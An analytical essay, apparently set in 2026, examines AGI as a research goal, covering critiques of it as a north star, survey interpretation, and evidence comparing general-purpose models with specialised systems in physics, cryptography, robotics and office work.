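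Excitement can also help research directly by drawing people to a problem and keeping them working on it for years. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that Brockman had been thinking about an AI that uses a computer as a person does since he started at OpenAI in 2015. Eleven years later, the company was selling a model that could fill in forms and work through spreadsheets. Brockman's enthusiasm for AGI may have been excessive, but it came with a specific technical aim that other people could test.

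Critics would have a much stronger case if they could show that emotion or money had changed the research in ways the evidence did not justify. One sign would be changing the definition of AGI to protect a promise. Researchers sometimes have good reasons to change a definition, for instance when a machine passes a test by an unexpected trick. The change is suspicious when it comes just after a failed forecast, makes the forecaster look right and has no other explanation. To detect this, outsiders need a record, made before the results came in, of what the forecaster would count as AGI.

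OpenAI's record gives some grounds for suspicion. Its charter has defined AGI by economically valuable work since 2018, and the company has its own benchmark for such work, GDPval. Yet TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* found no GDPval result in the launch materials. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gives OpenAI's definition as systems generally smarter than humans, which is a different standard. Brockman also told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces, although he had once expected a single big moment. He may have changed his view because he learned something, and a company can have many reasons to leave out a benchmark. But anyone who claims to have achieved AGI under the charter's definition ought to publish the most directly relevant result.

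A second sign would be that researchers responded to failed experiments by changing the promised date but not the method or the budget. A third would be that they avoided tests they might fail. ARC Prize did the opposite when it tested Astra and reported that its own forecast about human players had been wrong.

The industry's excitement had not persuaded most researchers either. In a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Models have improved enormously since then, so this forecast may now seem less plausible. But the survey shows that researchers could use the concept to disagree with the companies promoting it.

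### What remains of the case for funding

The evidence about motives gives funders a reason to ignore the promise of AGI when they decide how much to spend, but no reason to reject research on general intelligence. For example, a team testing whether training a model on mathematics improves its legal reasoning can say what result it expects, what would count as failure and what it would learn either way. A funder can judge that proposal without believing in a golden age or fearing extinction, and the result would be useful even if nobody ever built an AGI.

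Very large programmes need a stricter test because their size usually depends on the promise of AGI. If a government would not fund a data centre for its likely uses over the next few years, the case for it rests on AGI, and officials should ask for a definition of AGI, a date for achieving it, and a point at which they would stop funding. People with no stake in the outcome should judge whether the programme has met these terms. Officials should also compare the programme with other uses of the money, such as hospitals or ordinary scientific research, because a promise of unlimited abundance would make any price seem worth paying.

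## AGI as the shared goal of AI research

A north-star goal is a single distant aim that guides a whole research field. AGI can play this role in AI research even if no funder or contract requires it. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI is a bad north-star goal. Earlier researchers made the opposite complaint, that AI research had gone wrong because it no longer aimed at general intelligence.

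### How a distant goal affects daily choices

A few companies name AGI as a goal in their charters. Elsewhere it is mostly an informal goal, as Borhane Blili-Hamelin explained in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, an interview with Hendrix (2025). Nobody orders a university laboratory to pursue AGI, so its influence comes through many small decisions about funding, jobs and publications.

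Suppose a committee can fund either a better program for reading chest X-rays or a study of how a program could remember what it learned a month ago. A hospital would pay for the X-ray program. A committee whose goal is AGI would probably fund the memory study, because a general system needs lasting memory, while skill at reading X-rays would not carry over to much else. Both choices are reasonable, but the field would develop very differently depending on which one most committees made.

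The goal of AGI also affects who joins the field. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, points out that few students train for a career they consider impossible or undesirable. Salvaggio, who co-wrote the paper with Blili-Hamelin, told Hendrix that the field then rewards people who believe in AGI, and they go on to do more of the work. Most people in a laboratory staffed this way would work hard towards AGI without asking whether it was the right aim.

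The goal of AGI changes what counts as progress. In 2011 IBM's Watson program beat two champions at the quiz show Jeopardy!, a major success for anyone who wanted better question-answering software. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) took the win as evidence of the limits of narrow AI. To use Watson's technology for insurance or call-centre work, programmers would have had to rewrite much of it and people would have had to score new data by hand. It compared this to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

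### The complaint that AI had settled for less

Adams, Goertzel and colleagues repeated the complaint that AI had given up its original ambition and "largely settled for" narrow systems. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, had argued that slow progress and the demand for applications led many researchers to redefine AI in ways that left part of the job to people. A scheduling program, for example, works well once somebody has decided which facts matter and entered them. But deciding what matters is a large part of human intelligence, and researchers who always leave it to people will not discover how a machine could do it.

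Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the field's early leaders, described the same shift but was more hopeful. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) predicted that AI would soon return to general programs, which would use specialised programs as tools, as people do. Today's language models use calculators and search engines in much this way, though these models arrived more than two decades after his prediction.

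A team that improves an X-ray program has a customer, a clear measure of success and probably a paper by the end of the year, while a team that studies how learning carries over between unrelated tasks may have none of these. The field can therefore drift away from questions that no single customer will pay for, even if every team chooses sensibly. A shared goal helps by giving people credit for working on such questions.

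The goal of AGI may also keep researchers motivated. Nilsson, in *Routes to the Summit*, compares human-level AI to an unconquered peak and says that dreams start and sustain most expeditions. Salvaggio replies that anyone who needs an ambitious project can find one in the world's troubles. That is a good answer to the claim that scientists need AGI for inspiration, but it doesn't address the worry about drift, because researchers who turned to epidemics and floods might still build a separate program for each.

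The history of language models partly supports the case for a common goal. OpenAI aimed at human-level AI from its founding and put large sums into language models before it had much to sell. But the transformer, the neural-network design behind these models, came from Google researchers who tested it mainly on translation. That was the sort of ordinary applied problem whose "overwhelming dominance" Goertzel had lamented in the preface to the 2007 book. People who weren't aiming at generality therefore also contributed to general systems.

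### Nilsson's employment test

In a 2005 article quoted at length in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, Nilsson proposed replacing Turing's imitation game with an "employment test" for human-level AI. The test would measure progress by the fraction of the jobs people ordinarily do that machines could do acceptably. His sample list, from an American job bank, included receptionist, dishwasher, computer programmer, roofer's helper, and marriage and family counsellor. He expected some colleagues to object that nobody could ever automate all of these jobs. He answered by asking "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" and pointing out that people do all of them.

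The test is more concrete than most definitions of AGI, and it covers physical work, which many of them leave out. But the score would depend on how the list divided up the work. If every job title counted equally, automating the work of geographers would raise the score as much as automating that of retail salespeople, who are far more numerous.

The employment test also doesn't prevent the drift that worried Nilsson, because the quickest way to raise the score might be to build one special-purpose program after another. Nilsson rejected that route in the same article, as Adams and colleagues note, and argued for "educable systems" that would begin with modest abilities and learn any of thousands of jobs. But a thousand narrow programs could get the same score as one excellent learner. Adams and colleagues close this gap by requiring, in a list adapted from Laird and Wray, that the system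 handle new tasks without being reprogrammed.

Researchers who shared the goal of AGI still found it hard to work together. Adams and colleagues developed their roadmap around a workshop in Tennessee in October 2009, and found that they had no clear starting point or agreed target. There were nearly as many designs for an AGI as researchers. They decided to follow human development from birth to adulthood, and placed seven test scenarios along the way without prescribing a route between them. Apart from the technical problems, they thought the greatest obstacle was the lack of a common framework for collaborating and comparing results.

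### How a vague goal can mislead researchers

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six traps that make it harder to choose good research goals. They think these traps exist throughout AI research and that talk of AGI makes them worse.

One problem with treating AGI as a shared goal is the illusion of consensus. People who use the same word assume that they want the same thing, so they don't discuss their differences. Salvaggio cites a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. They first described AGI as able to do basically anything a person could do at a computer, only better, then as "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems", and finally as systems that could replace people in mentally demanding jobs. Salvaggio remarks that calculators would meet the last description. A government would need quite different plans for a machine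 that could do all office work than for one that could do some of it.

Open disagreement about what AGI means would be much less harmful than hidden disagreement. People also disagree about what privacy means, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite an argument that this disagreement helps the concept adapt to new technology.

A vague goal can also produce bad science, because almost any result can count as a step towards it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise a 2022 paper that treated a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination". Human imagination involves much more. If the researchers had said in advance what an imaginative model should be able to do, the experiment could have proved them wrong. Without a prediction, a team can explore freely, build something that works, and then present it as confirmation of a theory. Salvaggio compares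 this to concluding that a bridge understands gravity because it bears weight.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term "generality debt" for the problem developers create when they call a system general and put off deciding what it is for, what it should learn and how to test it. Like a programmer's shortcut, it has to be fixed later. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author who works at Hugging Face, gave Hendrix the example of training data. Developers combine newspapers, blog posts, fan fiction about the band NSYNC and pictures of cats, and call the mixture general. Because they haven't examined what is in it, they can't reasonably predict how the system will behave.

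It can be worth building a general model before deciding everything it will be used for. Developers who insisted on specifying every use in advance would never have built today's language models, which do many things that nobody planned. Problems arise when nobody later checks that the model suits a particular use, as when a hospital adopts a general model that no one has tested on patients like its own.

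Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, from the variety of tasks a system can do to whether its performance surprises people. They complain that most papers don't say which one they mean. But researchers can be precise about it. For example, a 2021 definition by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, included in the paper's appendix, separates the spread of tasks an agent can solve from the level of difficulty it can reach.

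### Whose goal it is

The remaining traps concern who chooses the goal and why. One is presumed value-neutrality, which means treating a decision about what matters as purely technical. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare intelligence to health, because nobody can define either without deciding which abilities or conditions are desirable. Joseph Weizenbaum, an early critic of AI, made a related point in 1976, writing that intelligence meant nothing without a frame of reference.

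Their example of the trap is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which looks like pure mathematics. Legg and Hutter could reasonably defend it as a definition by saying that they had only described a quantity, much as a physicist describes mass. But a laboratory that made maximising the score its goal would be making a choice of values, because it would be accepting the greater weight that the formula gives to simple environments.

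The values behind other definitions are easier to see. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. If that means paid work, caring for a frail parent counts when nursing home staff do it but not when a daughter does it unpaid.

The goal of human-level AI measures machines against people, which raises the question of whether machines should replace workers or help them. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that automating tasks can improve many workers' prospects by changing the skill premium, the extra pay that skilled people earn. Satellite navigation, for example, replaced knowledge that some taxi drivers had spent years acquiring, and allowed many more people to drive for a living. Because the experienced drivers lost an advantage, people who agree on the facts could still disagree about whether the change was good.

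In a goal lottery, researchers adopt a goal because of luck or incentives rather than its merits. For decades most researchers neglected neural networks, partly because gatekeepers held back unpopular ideas, while industry invested heavily in expert systems. The networks' return in the 2010s owed much to chips that could do many calculations at once. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see similar forces behind definitions of AGI based on economic value and behind the pursuit of top benchmark scores, and they suspect that even ARC-AGI mainly adds another leaderboard. But neural networks lost out when most of the field was building narrow programs, so although the episode is good evidence that research goals can be a lottery, it isn't evidence that AGI makes the lottery worse.

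Normalised exclusion means routinely leaving affected people and relevant experts out of decisions about what to build. Salvaggio observes that labour unions have had little say about AGI, although its developers mostly agree that it should transform work. Belief in a general machine could encourage this exclusion, because people who expect a system to be good at medicine, law and languages may see no need to consult doctors, lawyers or linguists. The cost of computing excludes others, since even top research universities have only a fraction of the computing power that many companies use.

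The public may not share the companies' goal either. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 57% of American adults surveyed did not want anyone to develop "expert-level AI" under current conditions. That includes 17% who thought nobody should ever develop it and 40% who wanted a halt until it was proved safe and controllable. The Institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development, so its choice of questions deserves scrutiny, but the result gives companies little reason to assume that the public supports their goal.

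### Whether to define AGI better or give it up

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make three recommendations. Researchers should state specific scientific, engineering and social goals, so that others can judge whether the goals are worthwhile and whether anyone has met them. The field should pursue many goals by many methods, and could share computing power more evenly among them. It should also involve users, affected communities, experts from other disciplines and the workers who label data in choosing its goals. They accept that a single shared goal may sometimes be crucial, as in responding to climate change, but they don't think AI researchers should start by assuming that the field needs one.

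One reply is to keep AGI as the goal but define it better. Morris and colleagues did some of this for DeepMind by defining levels of AGI and linking them to particular risks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues can't rule out a definition that avoids the traps, but they give three reasons to doubt it would be enough.

They argue first that people often want AGI as a goal because it offers the whole field one large vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. The conflict is real if AGI research receives most of the funding, but researchers can share a goal without using a single method. Adams and colleagues wanted a common goal and deliberately left open many ways to reach it.

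They also argue that "intelligence" and "general" have associations that no definition can remove. However carefully a scientist uses the words, someone else can use them to promise paradise or doom and ask for more money and power. The declarations of September 2026 support this, because the executives who announced AGI used none of the careful definitions that had been available for years. Still, this is mainly an argument against the term "AGI", which LeCun stopped using while continuing the research.

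Their last reason is that grand unifying stories tend to make it harder to tell hype from reality, and that people pursuing AGI often forget human needs. If the field insists on one overarching goal, they propose that it be to support and benefit human beings.

### Separating AGI's effect from ordinary incentives

These arguments depend on the claim that AGI makes existing problems worse. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues support it with examples, several of which have nothing to do with AGI. One is image software that labelled Black people as gorillas, which users first reported in 2015. It shows how developers can cause harm when they don't consult or test for the people their product affects, but the product was narrow AI. Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that every problem in the paper's section on bad science exists independently of AGI, and that the vagueness of the term makes these problems much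 worse.

Testing whether the goal of AGI leads researchers to exaggerate would require comparing research that aims at AGI with similar research that doesn't. A comparison that ignores where the papers come from could mislead. Suppose that 60% of papers from companies and 30% of papers from universities exaggerate their results, whether or not they aim at AGI. If companies write 80% of the papers that aim at AGI and 20% of the others, then 54% of the AGI papers will exaggerate, compared with 36% of the rest. Aiming at AGI would appear to raise the rate of exaggeration by 18 percentage points even though it had no effect.

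Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing papers from the same employer, on the same topic and in the same year. They could check whether each paper defines its terms, states its hypothesis before its results, and reports reproducible findings. An experiment would be better. A journal could send reviewers two versions of a manuscript that differed only in whether the introduction called the work a step towards AGI. If Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right, reviewers would hold the AGI version to a lower standard of evidence.

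Without such a study, the claim is more plausible for some traps than for others. A famous and vague term could well create an illusion of consensus, and developers can only accumulate generality debt if they promise generality. But companies would compete for high benchmark scores and buy enormous computers for any sufficiently profitable product, and removing AGI from their charters would not give universities more computing power.

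### Whether benefiting people is a clearer goal

Benefiting human beings is a better reason for research than building AGI for its own sake, but it is at least as vague a goal. It leaves open which people should benefit and how to weigh a large gain for a few against a small gain for many. Hardly anyone opposes it, so it could create an even stronger illusion of consensus. OpenAI's charter already says that AGI should benefit all of humanity, so the company could adopt the proposed goal without changing any of its projects.

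Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that there are well-established ways to find out whether a technology meets the needs of particular people, such as patients or consumers. For example, a team that builds a reading aid for blind people can ask them to try it and see whether they read more easily. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also suggest that democratic procedures could settle disagreements about the common good. Mitchell, who once worked for a company that made assistive technology, told Hendrix that the goal there was to assist people and that this didn't require AGI.

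Doctors have no exact definition of health, but they run good trials because each trial measures something definite, such as blood pressure or survival. Defenders of AGI as a research goal can similarly argue that even if AGI is a vague and distant aim, a team can still measure whether a program retains what it learned last month.

Specific tests could therefore make either goal more precise. The difference between the goals matters more when a test gives an unwelcome result. Suppose a new system learns faster than any before it but leaves its users worse informed. Researchers who aim to benefit people would have a reason to stop or change course, while those who aim only at AGI could count the system as a success.

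### What AI researchers chose in 2025

The best-known evidence about researchers' priorities comes from a survey in AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that also found wide doubt about scaling up current methods. The survey had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. Universities were the main employer or affiliation for 67%, and corporate research for 19%. North America accounted for 53% of respondents, Asia for 20% and Europe for 19%.

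One question asked respondents to choose between two priorities. Salvaggio reports that 77% preferred to prioritise AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit "over the direct pursuit of AGI." The other 23% chose AGI, as van der Weij notes in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Salvaggio takes this as a sign that most experts agree with him that better-defined goals should come first.

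A forced choice shows which option people rank higher, but not whether they reject the other one. The options here are also compatible, since AGI is a kind of system and an acceptable balance of risk and benefit is a standard that any system might meet. Someone who had spent a career on AGI could choose the standard, because nobody wants to build a dangerous AGI. Similarly, most surgeons asked to choose between operating at acceptable risk and pursuing a cure for cancer would probably choose acceptable risk, and we would learn nothing from this about their interest in curing cancer.

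Other answers confirm that the 77% was not a vote against AGI. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing* reports that 70% opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms were in place. If the same people answered both questions, at least 47% (77 + 70 − 100) put risk and benefit first and also opposed a halt. 82% thought AGI should be publicly owned if private companies developed it, so many respondents seem to have cared about who would control AGI as well as whether to build it.

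Press coverage changed the meaning of the choice. TechSpot wrote that only 23% were "focused on directly pursuing AGI", which turns a preference into a description of people's work. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* replaced "the direct pursuit of AGI" with "a race to AGI", which sounds reckless, so fewer people would want to endorse it.

The sample has limits too. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, but only 31% answered those on embodied AI (machines that act in the physical world). If participation in the AGI questions fell somewhere between those figures, the 77% is based on the answers of roughly 150 to 260 people. They may also have had stronger opinions about AGI than those who skipped the topic. They answered before the models of 2026 existed, so some may since have changed their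 minds about how soon AGI could arrive and how dangerous it might be.

A more informative survey would define AGI and ask researchers to divide a fixed budget among several goals, including AGI, medical tools, scientific theory and safer versions of existing systems. AAAI's 77% could include both researchers who would give AGI 30% of the money and researchers who would give it nothing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would want to persuade the first group to divide the money differently, but would not object to the second group's choice.

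## Whether research should aim at general or specialised systems

A funder who supports many goals instead of one still has to decide whether to pay for a single model that handles many tasks or a separate system for each. In February 2026, Goldfeder and colleagues argued for specialised systems and proposed a replacement for AGI as the field's aim. General-purpose models have since produced expert-level results in physics and cryptography, which makes the choice harder than it looked then.

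### The case for specialisation

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that because computing power, data and model parameters are limited, a system that concentrates them on one task will usually beat one that also has to cover unrelated tasks. They see the same pattern in nature, where a generalist animal has traits that suit several environments but are not ideal for any of them, and in business, where a company whose product isn't good enough for its market goes bankrupt. They expect customers to avoid AI models that are too costly or unreliable at the job they need done, even if those models can do many other jobs.

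Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Its developers designed its architecture and training process for that one problem, and in 2021 it set a new standard of accuracy. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that different AI systems should handle tasks as different as protein folding and folding laundry.

AlphaFold shows that a specialised system can perform extremely well, but not that it does so because it is specialised. A fair test would train two models with the same computing power and the same protein data, one on that data alone and the other on that data plus much other data, and compare their protein predictions. Goldfeder and colleagues don't report such a test. They expect, on theoretical grounds alone, that the second model would do worse.

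They also point out that general planning methods become hopelessly slow in the worst case. An agent that works in only one kind of environment can avoid this by taking shortcuts that would fail elsewhere. But a general system could take the same shortcuts if it recognised which kind of environment it was in, much as a person drives differently on ice.

### How training on one task affects another

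The most specific argument for specialisation is negative transfer, in which learning one task makes a system worse at another. A neural network learns by repeatedly making small adjustments to its parameters to reduce its error on the current examples. If two tasks share a parameter, training on one may increase it while training on the other decreases it.

Suppose a simple program rates customer comments by giving each word a fixed score. "Sick" is usually a bad sign in comments about a hospital but praise in skateboarding reviews. If the program trains on both, its score for "sick" will end up in between and suit neither. A bigger model that uses the surrounding words can learn both meanings, so negative transfer depends on the model's capacity as well as on the tasks.

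Shared training can also help, as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge. A small calculation shows when. Suppose a model has to estimate one number for each of two tasks, from n examples of each, and the random noise in each example has a variance of 1. The true numbers differ by d. The expected squared error for each task is

- 1/n if the model learns the tasks separately
- 1/(2n) + d²/4 if it combines the examples and uses one estimate for both.

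Combining the examples halves the error from noise, because there are twice as many of them, but adds an error from the compromise. With d = 0.2, the results are:

| Examples per task | Error with separate learning | Error with shared learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0105 |

Sharing parameters between tasks cuts the error by 40% when examples are scarce, but makes it about ten times as large when they are plentiful. A real network can share some parameters and keep others separate, but the calculation suggests that specialised systems have the best prospects when a task is unlike any other and has a huge amount of data. A new branch of physics, by contrast, offers few examples, so a model has to rely on what it learned from other subjects.

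Many large models reduce negative transfer by routing. A small network called a router sends each piece of text to one or a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Conflicting tasks can use different experts, so they interfere with each other less. A layer with 64 experts that uses one for each piece of text can store knowledge in the parameters of all 64, but does only about one expert's worth of computation.

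Goldfeder and colleagues see routing as an acknowledgement that specialisation works. But developers train the experts together as parts of one model, and the customer gets one system that does many things. They also allow that a general system might match a specialist if it "internally recovers specialization". If that exception is allowed, almost any success by a general model could count in favour of specialisation. A laboratory has to make the more practical decision of whether to train one model or several.

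### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument on the other side is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Sutton argued that methods that make good use of growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on experts' knowledge of a subject. In computer chess, for example, many researchers tried to program a grandmaster's understanding of the game, but Deep Blue won mainly by searching an enormous number of positions. The lesson is bitter because researchers enjoy building in what they know, and doing so often helps for a while.

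People often use Sutton's essay to defend large general models. Goldfeder and colleagues accept its lesson but distinguish engineers' knowledge of a subject from a system's focus on it. They expect that as computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but that the system will still benefit from focusing on proteins. DeepMind's AlphaZero illustrates the distinction. It used the same general learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, without studying human games, but DeepMind trained a separate, specialised network for each game.

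The bitter lesson is therefore compatible with specialisation but doesn't support it. Researchers with more computing power still have to find out whether it is more useful in a protein model or a broad one. Specialising also requires some knowledge of the subject, because engineers must decide in advance which data are relevant. A team that trained a physics model only on physics papers would leave out computer code and pure mathematics, which might have helped most. Training on nearly everything avoids that decision but requires more computation.

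### Physics and cryptography

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested five ordinary AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems from eleven areas of theoretical physics. They estimate that a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, but an expert in a neighbouring speciality considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra, with web access and standard coding software, solved 49 of them at an average cost of $2.33. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the weakest agent solved 21. Several more of Astra's answers at first seemed wrong, but in each case the error was in the human expert's solution.

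Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of these problems. People specialise partly because each field takes years to learn, but Astra's breadth did not noticeably reduce its accuracy. It still solved 46 problems without web access, which suggests it had memorised much of the literature during training.

The study didn't include an AI system built only for physics. Such a system could have beaten Astra by at most one problem, though it might have been cheaper or done better on harder questions. The 50 problems required known techniques rather than new theories. In the physicists' experience, current agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to an easier version when the original proves too hard. The physicists acknowledge that they haven't measured this and that other researchers' experiences may differ.

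General-purpose models have also found results that human specialists had missed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in the mathematical structure that HAWK relies on, and used it to reduce the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Finding the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher supervising the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice about managing the project.

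Mythos also improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher, that scrambles data in seven rounds instead of the full ten. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best but still far too slow to use. At first the model's answer was that nobody could improve on existing attacks, and a researcher had to keep prompting it to look for something new. After that it worked for days with very little guidance.

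Anthropic compared both attacks with the best published ones, and the results show that a general model can beat the previous work of human specialists. They don't show how it would compare with an AI trained only for cryptography, because Anthropic didn't make that comparison. They do count against the idea that broad training leaves a model with too little depth for expert work.

### Direct comparisons in robotics

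In robotics, unlike in physics and cryptography, general and dedicated AI systems have been compared on the same tasks. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares three language models, which the researchers did not train for robotics, with 40 public robot policies, programs that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The comparison used RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra, one of the language models, came first with an average success rate of 22.5% over 2,100 trials, but its results varied greatly between task categories.

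| Category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5, the best robot policy overall | Best result among the nine top-ranked robot policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 17.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Open-ended tasks | 31.0% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| **Average** | **22.5%** | **19.3%** | **24.3%** |

Astra did best where it had to work out what the task required. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at a task that involved solving an equation, while no robot policy succeeded at all. But it never inserted tubes into a rack, which the best robot policy did in 59% of attempts. In one attempt at building a tower, it knocked over the existing blocks as it reached for the next one.

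The comparison somewhat favours Astra over the robot policies, because Astra also received a written description of each task and of how the benchmark scored it. The result also does not show that general models as a class are good at robotics. With the same set-up, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% of trials and DeepSeek-Flash in 1.9%.

The last column of the table shows what an ideal team of dedicated systems could achieve. If an operator sent each category of task to the best robot policy for it, the average success rate would be 24.3%, slightly better than Astra's. Adding Astra to the team, for generalisation and open-ended tasks, would raise the average to 32.3%. These figures somewhat overstate what the teams would achieve, because they assume the operator already knew which system was best at each category. But they suggest that the general model and the dedicated ones are more valuable together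 than either is alone.

Other researchers have built such a combination. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), from the robotics company Galbot, paired Astra with a robot model called π0.5 and reached 48% success on a subset of the RoboDojo tasks. Across 50 trials, the pair used 625 million tokens, while Astra alone used 1.13 billion. A smaller trial in *VICTR* (2026) also found that Astra was a capable planner but that robot-specific policies were better at carrying out movements.

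These robot policies are narrow only by comparison with Astra. Each attempts dozens of different tasks. Developers build some of them by taking a model with broad knowledge of language and images from the web and training it to move a robot.

The general models have improved quickly since September. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by late November GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 had taken the top two places in its index of robot performance, ahead of every dedicated robot model. The best systems had also become much better at precision tasks, so the September results may understate what language models can now do.

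Playground, which evaluates robot software, suspects that the laboratories have been fine-tuning their models for robots. Earlier language models controlled robots about as well as their coding ability predicted, but GPT-6.2 Astra's rating was 382 points above that trend. On Playground's scale, this means its odds of outscoring a rival were about nine times those predicted. If Playground is right, part of the general models' lead comes from specialised training.

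Speed and cost still favour specialised systems. On a benchmark with real robots, the top language model fully completed only one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost $115. That is too slow for factory work, even if the model can also do many other kinds of task.

Language models' performance on household tasks is uneven too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave language models control of a simulated humanoid for ten tasks. The models practised each task five times, kept their notes and code, and then attempted it in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and had a perfect score at playing a toy piano. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. The test compared language models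 only with each other, so we can't tell from the results whether a dedicated laundry robot would do better.

### Ordinary office work

A model that can solve research problems in eleven areas of physics may still be unable to do most office jobs. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the models by the standards they apply to colleagues. In October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

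A second round in November tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

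These weaknesses resemble the ones the physicists noticed. The models are excellent at solving a clearly stated problem, but worse at deciding which problem to solve and which results matter. This is a reason to doubt that current models can replace a researcher, but not a reason to prefer specialised AI, because Epoch compared the models with people, and choosing a good research question is hard to turn into a narrow task with a checkable answer. A dedicated design program might produce better charts but still be unable to choose the one the report needed.

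### Many services instead of one agent

In a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer and futurist K. Eric Drexler proposed that broad capability could come from a large collection of AI services rather than a single general system. Each service would have a limited job, such as translating a text, designing a circuit or checking a proof. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could handle an unfamiliar task by building and testing a service for it. The collection could then be as versatile as an AGI without containing a single agent that does everything and pursues its own goals.

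Today's teams of models partly match this description. In the HAWK project, several copies of Anthropic's Mythos worked in parallel and exchanged messages. One dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work, and they discussed it until they agreed. The copies divided the work roughly as Drexler imagined, but they were all the same general-purpose model. Giving copies of a general model different jobs is often easier for a company than collecting data and training a specialist for each job.

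The *VICTR* trial comes closer to his idea of services that build other services, because a general model, Astra, wrote a narrow program for controlling a robot. Astra wrote the program before it controlled the robot, to send movement commands 30 times a second and stop the arms when necessary. The researchers then froze the program, and Astra used it throughout the trial, planning one to three seconds of movement at a time.

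Drexler's proposal therefore looks right about how people can organise AI systems, but its description of the components as narrow has so far been less accurate. The proposal also complicates the definition of AGI. If Astra and a set of robot policies can do far more together than any of them can alone, an evaluator has to decide whether to judge the model or the combined system.

### The evolutionary argument

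Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, looks at how long species survive to question an assumption shared by both sides of the debate about specialisation, that general intelligence would be valuable if we could build it. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, while horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without anything like general intelligence. Intelligence doesn't appear to have helped animals survive mass extinctions either. Mammals with larger brains face a higher risk of extinction today, because they have long pregnancies and small litters. As far as Klotz can tell, ours is the only species whose way of life has given it the means to destroy itself.

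Klotz concludes that the value of general intelligence is unproven, and that people who want to build AGI should have to show that the risks are manageable. He doesn't claim to have shown that intelligence is harmful overall.

The main weakness of this argument is that survival over millions of years is not what most people want from AI. Hospitals need correct diagnoses, and a cure for a disease would be worth having even if it didn't change how long our species lasts. Klotz accepts that survival is not the only measure of success, but replies that promises to solve humanity's most pressing problems are partly promises about survival. Preventing a pandemic does bear on survival, but most of the work people give to AI does not.

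The comparison is also uneven because it sets a group of related species, the horseshoe crabs, against a single young one, *Homo sapiens*. A typical species in the fossil record lasts only a few million years. Klotz acknowledges that we notice the ancient lineages because they survived and forget the simple creatures that died out.

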